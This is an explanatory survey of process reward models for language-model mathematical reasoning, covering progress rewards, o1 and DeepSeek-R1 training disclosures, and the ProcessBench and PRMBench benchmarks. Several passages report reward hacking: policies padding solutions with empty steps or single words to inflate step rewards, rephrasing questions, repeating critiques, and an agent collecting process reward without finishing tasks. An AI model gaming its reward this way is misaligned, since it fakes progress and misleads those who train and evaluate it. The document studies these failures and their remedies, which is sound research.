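Suppose one partial solution has a 60% chance of success and its next step lowers this to 55%, while another has a 20% chance and its next step raises this to 40%. A beam search that ranks by the chance of success prefers the first, although its latest step did harm. The change, which reinforcement learning calls the advantage, is −0.05 for the first step and +0.20 for the second. In symbols,

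A(sₕ, aₕ) = Q(sₕ, aₕ) − Q(sₕ₋₁, aₕ₋₁),

where sₕ is the solution before step aₕ, and Q is the chance of reaching the right answer after a step.

That chance depends on who finishes the solution. Setlur and colleagues measure progress with a separate model, the prover, written μ, and add it to the chance of success for the policy being trained, written π:

effective reward = Q^π(sₕ, aₕ) + α A^μ(sₕ, aₕ),

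where α sets the weight of progress. The policy can't serve as its own prover in training, because the standard algorithm already takes its own advantages into account, so adding them changes nothing.

A prover's success rate can't distinguish useful steps from useless ones if the prover is so weak that it fails from almost every step, or so strong that it succeeds from almost every step. Setlur and colleagues built provers of different strengths by giving the policy K attempts and counting a success if any attempt was right. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, then K attempts succeed with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. If a step raises p from 0.1 to 0.3, the prover's chance of success rises by 0.20 with one attempt and by 0.42 with four. With 32 attempts it rises by only 0.03, because the prover would almost certainly have succeeded without the step. In the search experiments on their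 smallest model, four attempts worked better than two or 32.

They also proved, for an idealised form of training, that a prover helps more when its advantages vary widely across the policy's possible steps, as long as those advantages don't conflict too much with the policy's own. A prover can therefore be weaker than the policy and still help it. In training, a two-billion-parameter prover worked best even for a nine-billion-parameter policy.

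On MATH, beam search with these rewards was more than 8% more accurate than best-of-N with an ORM. The headline estimate is 1.5 to 5 times less computation for the same accuracy, though the detailed results show up to ten times less for the smaller models. In reinforcement learning, progress rewards raised accuracy by about 7% over outcome rewards and needed five to six times fewer samples to reach the same accuracy. The trained policy also solved more problems at least once in N attempts, which DeepSeek's training had not achieved. Setlur and colleagues attribute this to exploration, since a useful step in a failed solution still earns credit and the policy therefore keeps trying it.

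This was the clearest success for step rewards in 2024, but Setlur and colleagues explicitly rejected the original idea behind them, the "conventional belief" that process rewards should mainly judge whether steps are correct or relevant. They want rewards that lead to right answers, and they think a policy may need "simpler, repetitive, and even incorrect steps" to get there. The gains from such rewards therefore don't support OpenAI's claim that process supervision is safer.

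### Padding for reward

The same month, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, showed how badly step rewards could fail. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen2 family with PPO, rewarding right answers and adding the scores of a PRM trained on rollout labels. The policy learned to write more and more short steps that did not help solve the problem. Asked for the tenth term of a sequence, it wrote steps such as "Understand pattern", "Find known numbers" and "Solve", which scored between 0.93 and 0.98. It then wrote single words like "ready" and "nothing", which each scored below 0.2 but still added to the total reward of 146.42.

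| Reward | Accuracy on MATH (%) |
|--|--|
| None (original model) | 24.90 |
| Right answers only | 30.58 |
| Right answers and ORM | 30.57 |
| Right answers and PRM | 11.16 |
| Right answers and PRM, with Clip | 30.30 |
| Right answers and PRM, with Delta | 30.68 |
| Right answers and PRM, with both | 31.44 |

The 11.16% figure comes from the first of five passes through the training data, because performance fell further in later passes. The ORM neither hurt nor helped performance, presumably because the policy already had the true result.

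Gao and colleagues proposed two repairs. *Clip* replaces each step's score r with min(r − η, 0), where η is a threshold. With η at 0.9, a step scoring 0.98 earns nothing and one scoring 0.12 loses 0.78, so an extra step can never raise the total. *Delta* gives each step its own score minus the next step's. Almost everything then cancels,

(r₁ − r₂) + (r₂ − r₃) + … + rₖ₋₁ = r₁,

where k is the number of steps and the last one earns only the reward for a right answer. However long the solution, the step rewards add up to the score of its first step. Progress rewards also cancel in this way, leaving only the total change in the prover's chance of success. Simpler remedies were less dependable. In tests on artificial solutions, a fixed penalty per step or an average over the solution's length could still favour repetition over a correct solution.

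The repairs stopped the collapse but raised the score by less than a point over training with the answer key alone. Setlur and colleagues found a much larger benefit, but they used different models and a reward designed around a separate prover.

Earlier teams may have missed the problem because their training setups limited it. Peiyi Wang and colleagues capped text at 512 tokens. DeepSeek capped it at 1,024 and adjusted the scores so that below-average steps counted against a solution. When Gao and colleagues adjusted the scores in a similar way, accuracy held at 29.66% early in training but fell to 12.36% by the fifth pass.

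This was close to an experiment that OpenAI did not run in 2023, in which a policy is trained against both kinds of reward model. The policy could exploit the step rewards in a way that it could not exploit the answer key or the ORM. This was partly because the step scores were added up. The PRM had also learned from rollouts rather than from people, but human labels might not have prevented the problem, because OpenAI counted neutral steps, such as restatements of the goal, as good.

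Setlur and colleagues found that if they rewarded each step by a strong prover's chance of success after it, instead of by how much the step changed that chance, the policy learned only to rephrase the question. The prover could solve the problem from a restatement, so every restatement scored well. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists common forms of reward hacking, including overly short steps, meaningless repetition and right answers reached by wrong logic.

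Padding remained a problem after 2024. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model trained to write critiques learned to repeat the same one, and its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell. *Cliff* (2026), which rewards steps up to the first mistake, guards against padding by requiring that a correct solution always earn more than a wrong one and that a wrong solution gain nothing by adding valid steps before its first mistake.

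*When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes a video-editing agent that kept earning process reward by gathering evidence with its tools, but often stopped before committing to a result. The researchers reduced the weight of the process reward to zero between the 20th and 30th updates and trained the agent on outcomes from then on. It then scored 0.568 on three types of task, compared with 0.559 for an agent trained on outcomes throughout.

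## November 2023 to January 2025: what o1, R1 and their rivals disclosed

While academic groups struggled to train models on step rewards in 2024, many outside researchers believed, on little evidence, that OpenAI had already succeeded. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model (a model trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers). OpenAI said that it had applied reinforcement learning to those chains of thought, but did not say what it had rewarded. DeepSeek gave a much fuller account of its rival model R1 in January 2025, and reported that it had tried PRMs and abandoned them. There is good evidence that the team behind PRM800K contributed to o1, but the common claim that PRM800K "led to" o1 is a guess if it means that o1 learned from step labels.

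### Q* and the first guesses

In November 2023, the week Sam Altman returned to OpenAI after the board had fired him, Reuters reported on an internal OpenAI project called Q* (republished by RNZ as *OpenAI's latest breakthrough a threat to humanity, board heard*, 2023). An unnamed source told Reuters that Q* could solve some grade-school math problems if it had vast computing resources. Reuters also described a team, formed from the earlier "Code Gen" and "Math Gen" groups, that was trying to improve existing models' reasoning, but it did not mention PRMs or search. Reuters could not verify what Q* could do, and The Decoder noted that a source for The Verge disputed the story's account of a warning letter to the board.

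The project's name brought PRMs into the discussion. Q is the usual symbol in reinforcement learning for the expected reward after an action, and A\* is a classic algorithm for searching a graph. Two days after the news broke, Lambert (2023), in *The Q\* hypothesis*, proposed that OpenAI was searching over reasoning steps. On his account, a model would branch its reasoning into a tree, a PRM would score every step, and OpenAI would then train a model on the stored trees and scores. OpenAI would use the "vast computing resources" to have AI label the steps instead of people. Specialists had been telling Lambert about PRMs privately for six months, and PRM800K was already public.

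Lambert's guess fitted the clues, but so would almost any method that used a lot of computation to improve a model's mathematics. He said that researchers had published very little on how to use PRMs in reinforcement learning, so he was crediting OpenAI with solving a problem that nobody had solved in public. He had called an earlier version of his idea a "tin hat theory", and he thought the experiment would be fun even if it was not Q*.

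### What OpenAI said about o1

OpenAI's announcement of o1, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), attributes the model's abilities to a large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm that teaches it "how to think productively using its chain of thought". With one attempt per problem, o1 solved 74% of the 2024 AIME, compared with 12% for GPT-4o, and 94.8% of MATH, where OpenAI had reached 78.2% with its PRM in 2023.

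OpenAI (2024) repeated in its December system card that it had trained o1 with large-scale reinforcement learning to reason using chain of thought. That description fits outcome-based reinforcement learning, but it also fits training in which a PRM scored the reasoning.

The closest thing to a PRM in the announcement is "a learned scoring function". When OpenAI used it to rank 1,000 solutions to each AIME problem, accuracy rose to 93%, compared with 83% for majority voting among 64. At the International Olympiad in Informatics, OpenAI used a scoring function and two sets of test cases to choose which 50 programs to submit for each problem from a version of o1 with extra training in programming. This raised the score to 213 points, from 156 for choosing at random. OpenAI did not say whether the function scored steps or whole solutions, or whether it was used in training. PRMs had been most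 successful at choosing among finished solutions, which is how OpenAI used the function, but ORMs can also be used this way.

In October three members of OpenAI's o1 team gave a public talk, also called *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024). Giambattista Parascandolo explained that people rarely write down their inner monologue, so a model had little text from which to learn to think at length. The team therefore let the model develop its own way of reasoning through reinforcement learning. Ahmed El-Kishky listed error correction among the behaviours that emerged in training. When a listener asked whether o1 was good only at mathematics because its reward model had focused on the subject, the researchers rejected the premise and pointed to o1's results in science and law. They did not say whether there was a reward model.

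OpenAI wrote that it "cannot train any policy compliance or user preferences onto the chain of thought", because it wanted to monitor the model's unaltered reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Some readers took this as evidence against process supervision, but OpenAI could have followed this rule and still scored steps for correctness, since a reward for correct algebra enforces neither a content policy nor a user's preferences. The rule's exact scope is unclear, because OpenAI reported in the same post that it had taught o1 its safety rules and how to reason about them.

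Lightman made the most informative remark in a podcast interview, Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*. He had spent most of his two and a half years at OpenAI trying to make models better at mathematics, and the team had built various specialised systems for it. Then a model trained with the new method scored higher on their mathematics tests than "any of our other attempts, any of our bespoke systems". Its chains of thought also looked different. When it got stuck, it would write that something was wrong and look for another approach, which Lightman had doubted a language model would ever do.

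Lightman did not say whether the bespoke systems included PRMs, though it would be surprising if the team had left out its best-known one. If they did, a new method had overtaken the 2023 approach, which makes it harder to describe o1 as a larger version of that approach. But Lightman did not say what the new method rewarded, so it may have included step scores. His colleague Noam Brown recalled that the researchers had long discussed how to get a model to backtrack. He said they then tried simply letting it think for longer, "at least as a baseline", and found that backtracking and self-correction appeared almost by themselves. This suggests that the model could learn to recover from wrong steps without anyone labelling them, but it doesn't rule out a PRM somewhere in the training.

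### Rebuilding o1 on a guess

Outside OpenAI, process rewards became a leading explanation of how o1 worked. *o1 a technical primer* suggests that OpenAI might have used a verifier in one of four ways: to filter whole solutions, to score partial ones, to guide a search, or to help combine several attempts into one long chain that contains mistakes and corrections. According to the primer, the computer scientist Sasha Rush thought that something involving process rewards was the most likely. *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024), another guide, suggests that o1 probably used a PRM for mathematics and code because the chains of reasoning there are long. *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought*, a news article, states as fact that training rewarded the models for desired reasoning steps, but also notes that OpenAI had not disclosed how it trained them.

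These accounts agree partly because they drew on the same material. Rush's *o1 tutorial* lists its sources as discussions with experts, the published literature and "Rumors from social media". That literature discussed many PRMs, including OpenAI's own, so anyone who reasoned from it was likely to conclude that PRMs were involved.

Qin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *O1 Replication Journey*, built a system on this guess within four weeks of o1's release. They studied the eight chains of thought that OpenAI had published and noticed how often words like "wait" and "alternatively" marked a change of direction. They reasoned that a model could learn to backtrack only from examples in which someone had identified the wrong steps, and that this required a reward model for steps. Their method had four stages:

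1. A seven-billion-parameter model proposes several possible next steps at every point, so that each problem grows into a tree.
2. A step judge removes most of the wrong branches. Without it, three choices at each of ten levels would produce 59,049 steps at the last level alone.
3. A program walks through the tree, sometimes entering a wrong branch, recording why it is wrong and returning to the correct path.
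4. GPT-4o rewrites the result as one continuous train of thought.

The reconstruction first used Math-Shepherd, which did poorly on hard problems, to judge steps. The researchers therefore replaced it with OpenAI's o1-mini, a close relative of the model they were trying to explain. In one comparison against labelled solutions, o1-mini scored 0.855 and Math-Shepherd 0.734 on F1, which balances false alarms against misses.

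Qin and colleagues then trained models to imitate 327 of these long solutions. On OpenAI's 500 held-out MATH problems, one model reached 47.0%, compared with 38.6% when it learned from the direct solutions in the same trees. A second model reached 42.8% instead of 34.8%. So examples of recovery from mistakes help small models, but both scores were far below o1's 94.8%, and they don't show how OpenAI obtained its result. The researchers used the step judge only to prepare examples for imitation, and left process rewards in reinforcement learning for later. They called their explanation of o1 a hypothesis without enough evidence, though in the abstract they wrote of having "successfully decoded" a crucial component. By November they preferred distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's output. *O1 Replication Journey -- Part 2* (2024) describes this as a cheaper and more reliable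 source of long chains of thought.

### Why DeepSeek gave up on PRMs

DeepSeek showed publicly that a model could learn to backtrack without feedback on individual steps. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone, using GRPO. Solutions earned one reward for a correct result and another for putting the reasoning and answer in the required format. A program compared mathematical answers with a key and ran code against tests. Neither reward depended on whether individual steps were right. During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, its solutions grew longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches.

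R1 itself started from a few thousand examples with more readable reasoning, and learned mathematics and code from the same kind of reward. It reached 79.8% on the AIME, compared with the 79.2% OpenAI had reported for the December 2024 version of o1. Step rewards were therefore not necessary to match o1 on this competition, though OpenAI may still have used them.

DeepSeek rewarded one property of R1's reasoning besides its format. R1-Zero tended to mix English and Chinese, so DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the intended language. This made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered performance, a positive alignment tax in Leike's sense. The reward applied to the chain of thought as a whole and did not assess whether its steps were correct.

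DeepSeek listed PRMs among its unsuccessful attempts and gave three reasons, one of which was that a step is hard to define in general reasoning. Lightman and colleagues had avoided this problem by training GPT-4 to write one step per line, but R1-Zero developed its own style. When asked to solve √(a − √(a + x)) = x, an intermediate version of R1-Zero squared both sides, expanded the result into a fourth-degree equation, then wrote "Wait, wait" and started again by squaring both sides. It is unclear where one step ends and the next begins. The interruption is neither correct nor incorrect, and the algebra before it contains no mistake, so correctness labels would not distinguish this detour from progress.

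DeepSeek also found it hard to determine whether a step is correct. A solution from Qin and colleagues' model shows how self-correction adds to the difficulty. The problem gives the product of 3t² + 5t + a and 4t² + bt − 2 and asks for a + b. The model correctly found b = 2, but an arithmetic slip gave it a = −3.5. It tested this value on another term and wrongly accepted −10 − 7 as equal to −16. It found the error only when it checked the last term, then corrected a to −3 and gave the right answer, −1. A labeller following OpenAI's rule would stop at the slip and never credit the correction. Rollouts from the slip would often reach −1, because checking the last term reveals the error, so the slip's hard label would probably be "correct".

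DeepSeek added that human labels do not scale. R1-Zero's training took 10,400 updates with 512 solutions each, or about 5.3 million solutions, some of them tens of thousands of tokens long. PRM800K covered 75,000 much shorter solutions. DeepSeek would have needed labels for only a sample of R1-Zero's solutions, but it would have had to keep collecting them as the model's way of reasoning changed.

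The remaining reason was reward hacking, which DeepSeek considered inevitable once a learned PRM supplies the reward. For example, the policy that Gao and colleagues trained in 2024 padded its solutions with steps like "Understand pattern". DeepSeek also encountered the problem with a reward model for helpfulness, which it used to train R1 on general questions whose answers no program can check. It found that too many updates with this reward could lead to hacking, so it used such rewards only in the last 400 of that stage's 1,700 updates. A PRM for reasoning would have had to remain reliable over thousands of updates. Retraining it whenever the policy began exploiting a weakness would have taken more computing power and complicated the training process.

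This is the best first-hand evidence from a leading developer. DeepSeek had experience with the method, since its researchers had helped to create Math-Shepherd and step rewards had done better in its own small-scale test in early 2024. The much longer training of R1-Zero may explain the reversal, since it gives a policy more time to find flaws in a reward model. But DeepSeek published no measurements from its failed attempts and did not report the PRM's size, the source of its labels or what the hacking looked like, so nobody can tell whether a better PRM would have worked.

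DeepSeek's conclusion was also narrower than it appears in many later summaries. It still thought PRMs were good at ranking finished solutions and guiding search, but said that in large-scale reinforcement learning their benefits were small for the extra computation. It cautioned that its failures did not rule out building good reasoning models with PRMs. It also avoided learned *outcome* rewards for reasoning, because it feared they would be hacked too. Its objection was mostly to learned rewards of any kind, and only the difficulties of defining and judging steps are specific to process supervision.

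### Kimi and Qwen

Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, published its technical report on Kimi k1.5 in the same month as R1 and also said it had not used PRMs. Its reason, which DeepSeek had not given, was that a reward based on the value of each step would discourage a wrong step even if the model then noticed the mistake and recovered. Moonshot wanted the model to practise this kind of trial and error. Rewarding only the final answer gives credit to the whole attempt, including the recovery.

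Alibaba's Qwen team disclosed less at first, releasing QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model, in November 2024 without a technical report. When it announced the finished QwQ-32B in March 2025, the team said it had checked the final answers to mathematics problems and run code against tests, rather than scoring either with a traditional reward model.

The preview model's scores are not evidence of step rewards either. DeepSeek applied its own reinforcement learning to a Qwen base model of the same size and got similar results, scoring 47.0% on the 2024 AIME to the preview's 50.0%, and 91.6% on MATH to the preview's 90.6%. It also trained Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released the month before o1 and so could not have learned from o1's output. The trained model scored 22.3% on the AIME, while Qwen's own instruction-trained version scored 7.9%. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*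 later described reasoning models in general as the product of extensive reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, alongside training on human preferences.

### Did PRM800K lead to o1?

The statement combines several claims, and the evidence for them varies widely.

| Claim | Evidence | Basis |
|--|--|--|
| Lightman worked on both PRM800K and o1 | Documented | The PRM800K paper and his interview with Sequoia Capital |
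| His mathematics team contributed to OpenAI's reasoning models | Documented | Press reporting based partly on an interview with him |
| Work on PRM800K taught the team things that helped with o1 | Inferred | The same people kept working on the same kind of problem |
| The scoring function that ranked o1's solutions came from the PRM work | Weakly inferred | It did a similar job, but OpenAI did not describe it |
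| Step rewards helped to train o1 | Guessed | Published papers, rumours and o1's behaviour |
| PRM800K's own labels helped to train o1 | Guessed | No direct evidence |

The press reporting is a TechCrunch article, *Inside OpenAI's quest to make AI do* (2025), which identifies Lightman's team as MathGen and describes it as "considered instrumental" to OpenAI's reasoning models. This supports the view that the effort to improve mathematical reasoning, which produced PRM800K among other things, eventually led to o1. It doesn't establish whether process supervision was part of the final method, a useful lesson along the way, or an earlier attempt that the final method replaced. Lightman's comment about the bespoke systems makes the last possibility more plausible than the usual account suggests.

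Secondary accounts are unreliable here, because some are wrong even about models whose developers published the rewards they used. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) describes R1 as using a stepwise reward model based on human labels of each step's correctness, although DeepSeek reported using no learned reward model for reasoning.

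## Late 2024 onward: open-weight reward models and step-error benchmarks

DeepSeek gave up on PRMs for large-scale training but still thought them useful for ranking finished solutions. By January 2025 several developers had published the weights of their PRMs (the numbers that define a trained network), so anyone could download one and rank solutions by step scores without collecting labels. New benchmarks soon showed that most of these models were bad at finding wrong steps. The main exception came from Alibaba's Qwen team, which also worked out why the usual test had hidden the weakness.

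### Reward models that anyone could download

Skywork, a team at the Chinese company Kunlun, released two PRMs in November 2024, built on the 1.5-billion- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct models. Skywork's community licence allows commercial use under certain conditions. The model card does not give the source or number of the training labels, so users could not tell whether a high score was meant to indicate a correct step or a solution likely to succeed.

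Skywork used its PRMs to choose among 64 solutions per problem on seven mathematics tests. On solutions from Skywork's own eight-billion-parameter generator, the larger PRM averaged 67.3% and majority voting 62.9%. An ORM from Qwen reached 68.6% and also beat Skywork's PRMs with two other generators. It had 72 billion parameters, however, and its size alone may explain the advantage. Skywork scored each solution by averaging its step scores, so many good steps can mask one bad step. It published no results on locating errors and listed step-level evaluation among its plans.

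Two months later the Qwen team released Qwen2.5-Math-PRM in 7-billion and 72-billion-parameter versions. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team started from Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct models and collected about 500,000 problems with known answers, with six to eight solutions to each. The step labels came from rollouts and a second language model acting as a judge, so no person labelled any steps. The smaller base model carries the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, according to the page for a later derivative, *Qwen2.5 Math 7B SHARP Step*. A fine-tuned version can carry different terms, so a company that wants to sell a product built on the PRM has to check the PRM's own licence.

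### ProcessBench: find the first wrong step

Developers had mostly judged PRMs by best-of-N accuracy, which depends heavily on the generator and doesn't measure whether the PRM can find a mistake. PRM800K's test portion was inadequate for measuring this, since it has only 90 suitable complete solutions. Most of the other solutions stop at the first wrong step, which reveals where the mistake is.

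In December 2024 the Qwen team also released *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a set of 3,400 solutions in which experts had marked the first error. It has 400 solutions to problems from GSM8K and 1,000 each to problems from MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, all existing test sets. The last two contain olympiad-level mathematics. Twelve open-weight models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote the solutions. The researchers picked equal numbers with right and wrong final answers, and had a language model redraw the paragraph breaks so that each step was a complete thought.

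In ProcessBench, a model must name the earliest wrong step in a solution or declare the whole solution correct. One problem is to find a whole number n between 0 and 180 such that cos n° = cos 568°. The given solution correctly reduces 568° to 208°, then claims in its third step that cos θ = cos(180° − θ). The two sides have opposite signs, so the model should name step 3. ProcessBench ignores everything after the first error because it is debatable whether valid algebra on a wrong number is correct.

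The annotators had doctoral-level training in mathematics and had passed an exam, but they hesitated over problems they could not solve, so the researchers gave them reference solutions. Three annotators marked each solution, and if they disagreed, up to two more joined until three agreed. The team discarded about 30% of solutions, mainly for lack of agreement. On the flawed Omni-MATH solutions the team kept, the first three annotators had agreed less than half the time.

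The annotations also give trace-error rates for harder problems than DeepMind had used in 2022. Among solutions with right answers, 3.5% contained a wrong step on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. Zheng and colleagues took this as evidence of a limit to training on final answers. However, the solutions came from 2024 models that were not reasoning models, and the annotators counted a missing justification as an error. Even so, the rate rose steeply enough with difficulty that a right answer to an olympiad problem was weak evidence of sound reasoning.

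### Working out a score

ProcessBench scores each test set by the harmonic mean of two accuracies,

F1 = 2ab / (a + b),

where a is the share of flawed solutions in which the model names exactly the right step, and b is the share of sound solutions that it passes. On MATH, Math-Shepherd found the first error in 18.0% of the 594 flawed solutions and passed 82.0% of the 406 sound ones. Its score is

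F1 = 2 × 18.0 × 82.0 / (18.0 + 82.0) = 29.5.

An ordinary average of the two accuracies would be 50. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower figure, so a model can't score well by approving nearly every solution. A model that approves every solution gets a = 0 and an F1 of zero.

These were the main results when the benchmark came out. The last three models are general language models prompted to criticise each solution.

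| Model | Average | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|--|--|--|--|--|--|
| Math-Shepherd, 7B | 31.5 | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 |
| Skywork's larger PRM, 7B | 42.1 | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math trained on PRM800K, 7B | 56.5 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |
| GPT-4o | 61.9 | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 71.5 | 88.0 | 78.7 | 57.8 | 61.3 |
| o1-mini | 87.9 | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 |

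Zheng and colleagues trained a simple baseline on PRM800K, and overall it beat every open-weight PRM then available. Skywork's model had the same base and did slightly better on grade-school problems, but its score fell by more than two-thirds on the olympiad sets. The baseline's training carried over to harder problems, even though PRM800K covers only MATH problems. The dataset's human labels were still the best public data for training a model to find mistakes eighteen months after OpenAI published them.

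### Three ways to label the same steps

The Qwen team first tried to train a PRM on rollout labels alone. None of its early PRMs beat majority voting at choosing among eight solutions, and those trained on rollout labels were much worse at locating errors than the PRM800K baseline. Zhang and colleagues then compared label sources, starting from the same seven-billion-parameter model each time. The best-of-8 score is the average accuracy on seven tests, where majority voting reached 66.2%.

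| Source of step labels | Solutions | Best-of-8 | ProcessBench |
|--|--|--|--|
| Rollouts (Math-Shepherd's data) | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 |
| Rollouts (Qwen's data) | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Model judge (Qwen's data) | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

The most controlled comparison is between rollouts and the judge on Qwen's data, where only the labels differ. The judge, a general model with 72 billion parameters, checked each solution's steps in order. Rollout labels gave better results on GSM8K, but on Omni-MATH the PRM trained on them accepted only 54.4% of the error-free solutions and found the first error in 12.1% of the flawed ones. With the judge's labels, these figures were 95.4% and 22.3%. The comparison with PRM800K is less controlled, since its solutions came from GPT-4 and covered different problems, but the PRM trained on its human labels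 scored ten points higher with less than a third of the data.

Zhang and colleagues explain that rollouts estimate the chance of success, as Yu and colleagues had pointed out in 2023, rather than whether a step is correct.

### How best-of-N rewards the wrong skill

On Qwen's own data and on PRM800K, the ranking by best-of-N accuracy is the reverse of the ranking by error detection. The labels that produced the best model at finding errors produced the worst of the three at selecting answers, though the three differed by only a point in selection. A developer who looked only at best-of-N accuracy would have chosen rollout labels, which also cost less.

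Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to solutions that reach the right answer through faulty steps. Suppose that only one of eight solutions to a hard problem reaches the right answer, and it does so through a bad step. A strict PRM gives it a low score and selects a solution with a wrong answer, which best-of-N counts as a failure. A lenient PRM selects the flawed solution, which counts as a success. This will happen more often on harder problems.

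To find out how lenient existing PRMs were, the researchers tested them on ProcessBench solutions with right answers but wrong steps. On the 259 from Omni-MATH, Math-Shepherd found the error 14.7% of the time and Skywork's larger PRM 13.1%, compared with 28.2% for the PRM800K baseline. Checking the final answer alone can't catch these errors, and the PRMs missed most of them.

Zhang and colleagues also looked at which step each PRM scored lowest. That step largely decides a solution's rank when the solution's score is the product or minimum of its step scores. For Math-Shepherd, Skywork's larger PRM and two others, the lowest-scoring step was the final one, which contains the answer, in more than 40% of solutions. They concluded that optimising for best-of-N had turned these PRMs into something like ORMs.

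The pattern is real, but there is less evidence for its cause. Math-Shepherd was trained on rollout labels, and the label for the final step records only whether the answer is right. Such labels could make the final score decisive even in a model never tuned for best-of-N. The two causes probably reinforce each other, since best-of-N gives developers no reason to replace rollout labels with better ones.

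A PRM trained on rollouts might then rank solutions best by its last score alone, since that score already takes the whole solution into account. Zhang and colleagues found this for several PRMs, while PRMs trained on human or judge labels did better with the product or minimum of the step scores. The original Math-Shepherd performed about the same either way, averaging 64.1% with the last score and 64.2% with the product.

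This result fits poorly with OpenAI's claim of a negative alignment tax. OpenAI had measured the benefit of process supervision by best-of-N, where a PRM can lose points for rejecting unsound solutions that reach the correct answer. In Qwen's comparison, the PRM trained on human labels did slightly worse than majority voting, which needs no reward model. The conditions were much less favourable to the PRM than in 2023, with a small PRM, eight samples instead of 1,860, and a generator that already solved 87.1% of MATH by voting. But they resembled the conditions most users of an open-weight PRM would face.

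### Keeping only the labels that agree

As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues kept a solution for training only if the rollout labels and the judge's labels put the first error at the same step, or if neither marked an error. About 40% of the 860,000 solutions met this condition. A PRM trained on them did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all of the judge's labels, and much better than one trained on all of the rollout labels.

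Consensus filtering would remove the solution to 3(x − 4) + 2 = 11 in which two slips cancel, because its hard labels mark every step correct but a competent judge would reject step 2. Removing the solution doesn't settle which verdict is right. It keeps the PRM from learning that step 2 is correct, but it also takes a useful example of a trace error out of the training set.

Filtering also affected the choice between hard labels, which mark a step correct if any of eight rollouts succeeds, and soft labels, which record the share that succeed. The two gave similar results on the 3 million unfiltered solutions, but hard labels were clearly better after filtering cut the set to 1.5 million. The researchers reasoned that a sound step should get a full score even if the completer often fails after it. The PRM also got worse as they required more successful rollouts to label a step correct.

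They made the released models this way, with the following results:

| Reward model | Best-of-8 | ProcessBench |
|--|--|--|
| Majority voting | 66.2 | – |
| Skywork PRM, 7B | 64.8 | 42.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 7B | 67.6 | 73.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 72B | 69.3 | 78.3 |
| Qwen's ORM, 72B | 68.9 | 38.9 |

The smaller PRM beat voting on all seven tests and located errors better than GPT-4o. It also scored higher on ProcessBench than the judge that had helped label its data (61.2), presumably because the rollouts had exposed many of the judge's mistakes. On the Omni-MATH solutions with right answers and wrong steps, it found 56.0% of the errors, twice the baseline's share. A PRM can therefore check steps more strictly and also select solutions better, and the conflict between the two came partly from bad labels.

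At selecting correct solutions, though, the large PRM barely differed from the ORM of the same size. The ORM was slightly ahead when the team used a larger generator, and 1.3 points ahead when it chose among 64 solutions on a different group of tests. Step labels clearly helped with finding mistakes, where the PRM's score was twice as high. Zhang and colleagues left open how best to use PRMs in reinforcement learning.

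### PRMBench and the kinds of error

ProcessBench records where an error is but not what kind it is. In *PRMBench*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) sorted test cases into nine categories, mostly by type of error. They took correct solutions from PRM800K and had GPT-4o introduce specific errors into most of them, such as a redundant step, circular reasoning, a missing condition or a theorem applied where it does not hold. One category contains different correct solutions to the same problem, which a model should not mark as wrong. The benchmark has 6,216 cases with 83,456 step labels. Volunteers checked a tenth of the cases and judged more than 92% of the changes valid.

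The benchmark combines an F1 score for sound steps with one for faulty steps, so that random guessing gets 50. People scored 83.8. The best models, o1-mini and a Gemini 2.0 reasoning model, both scored 68.8, though o1-mini's score covers only 394 cases. Qwen's large PRM reached 68.2, Skywork's larger one 65.1, and Math-Shepherd 47.0, which is worse than chance. Some PRMs approved almost everything, including two that judged at least 95% of the sound steps correctly but averaged only 17% on the faulty ones.

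PRMs did worst at detecting redundancy and circular reasoning. This partly reflects a difference in standards, since OpenAI had counted harmless restatements as good steps. But Gao and colleagues' policy also exploited tolerance of redundancy by padding its solutions.

Song and colleagues also tested whether PRMBench scores predict best-of-8 accuracy. Across seven PRMs, Somers' D between the two rankings was −0.05, where 1 means the rankings agree completely, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means they are reversed. Math-Shepherd had the lowest PRMBench score but chose right answers slightly more often than Qwen's smaller PRM, which had the highest. Seven models are too few to rule out a modest relationship, but the result is consistent with Qwen's finding that best-of-N accuracy is not a usable measure of whether a PRM can detect errors.

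### Harder tests and the latest scores

Both benchmarks rely on solutions from models that are now old. *Hard2Verify* (2025) instead uses leading models' answers to open-ended problems from very recent mathematical olympiads. These problems often have no final answer to check. It also grades more strictly, counting a step as wrong if it builds on an earlier mistake, as a competition would. *LSR-Ben* (2026) covers scientific and logical reasoning rather than mathematics. Across 22 PRMs and general language models, it reports markedly weaker error detection than in mathematics.

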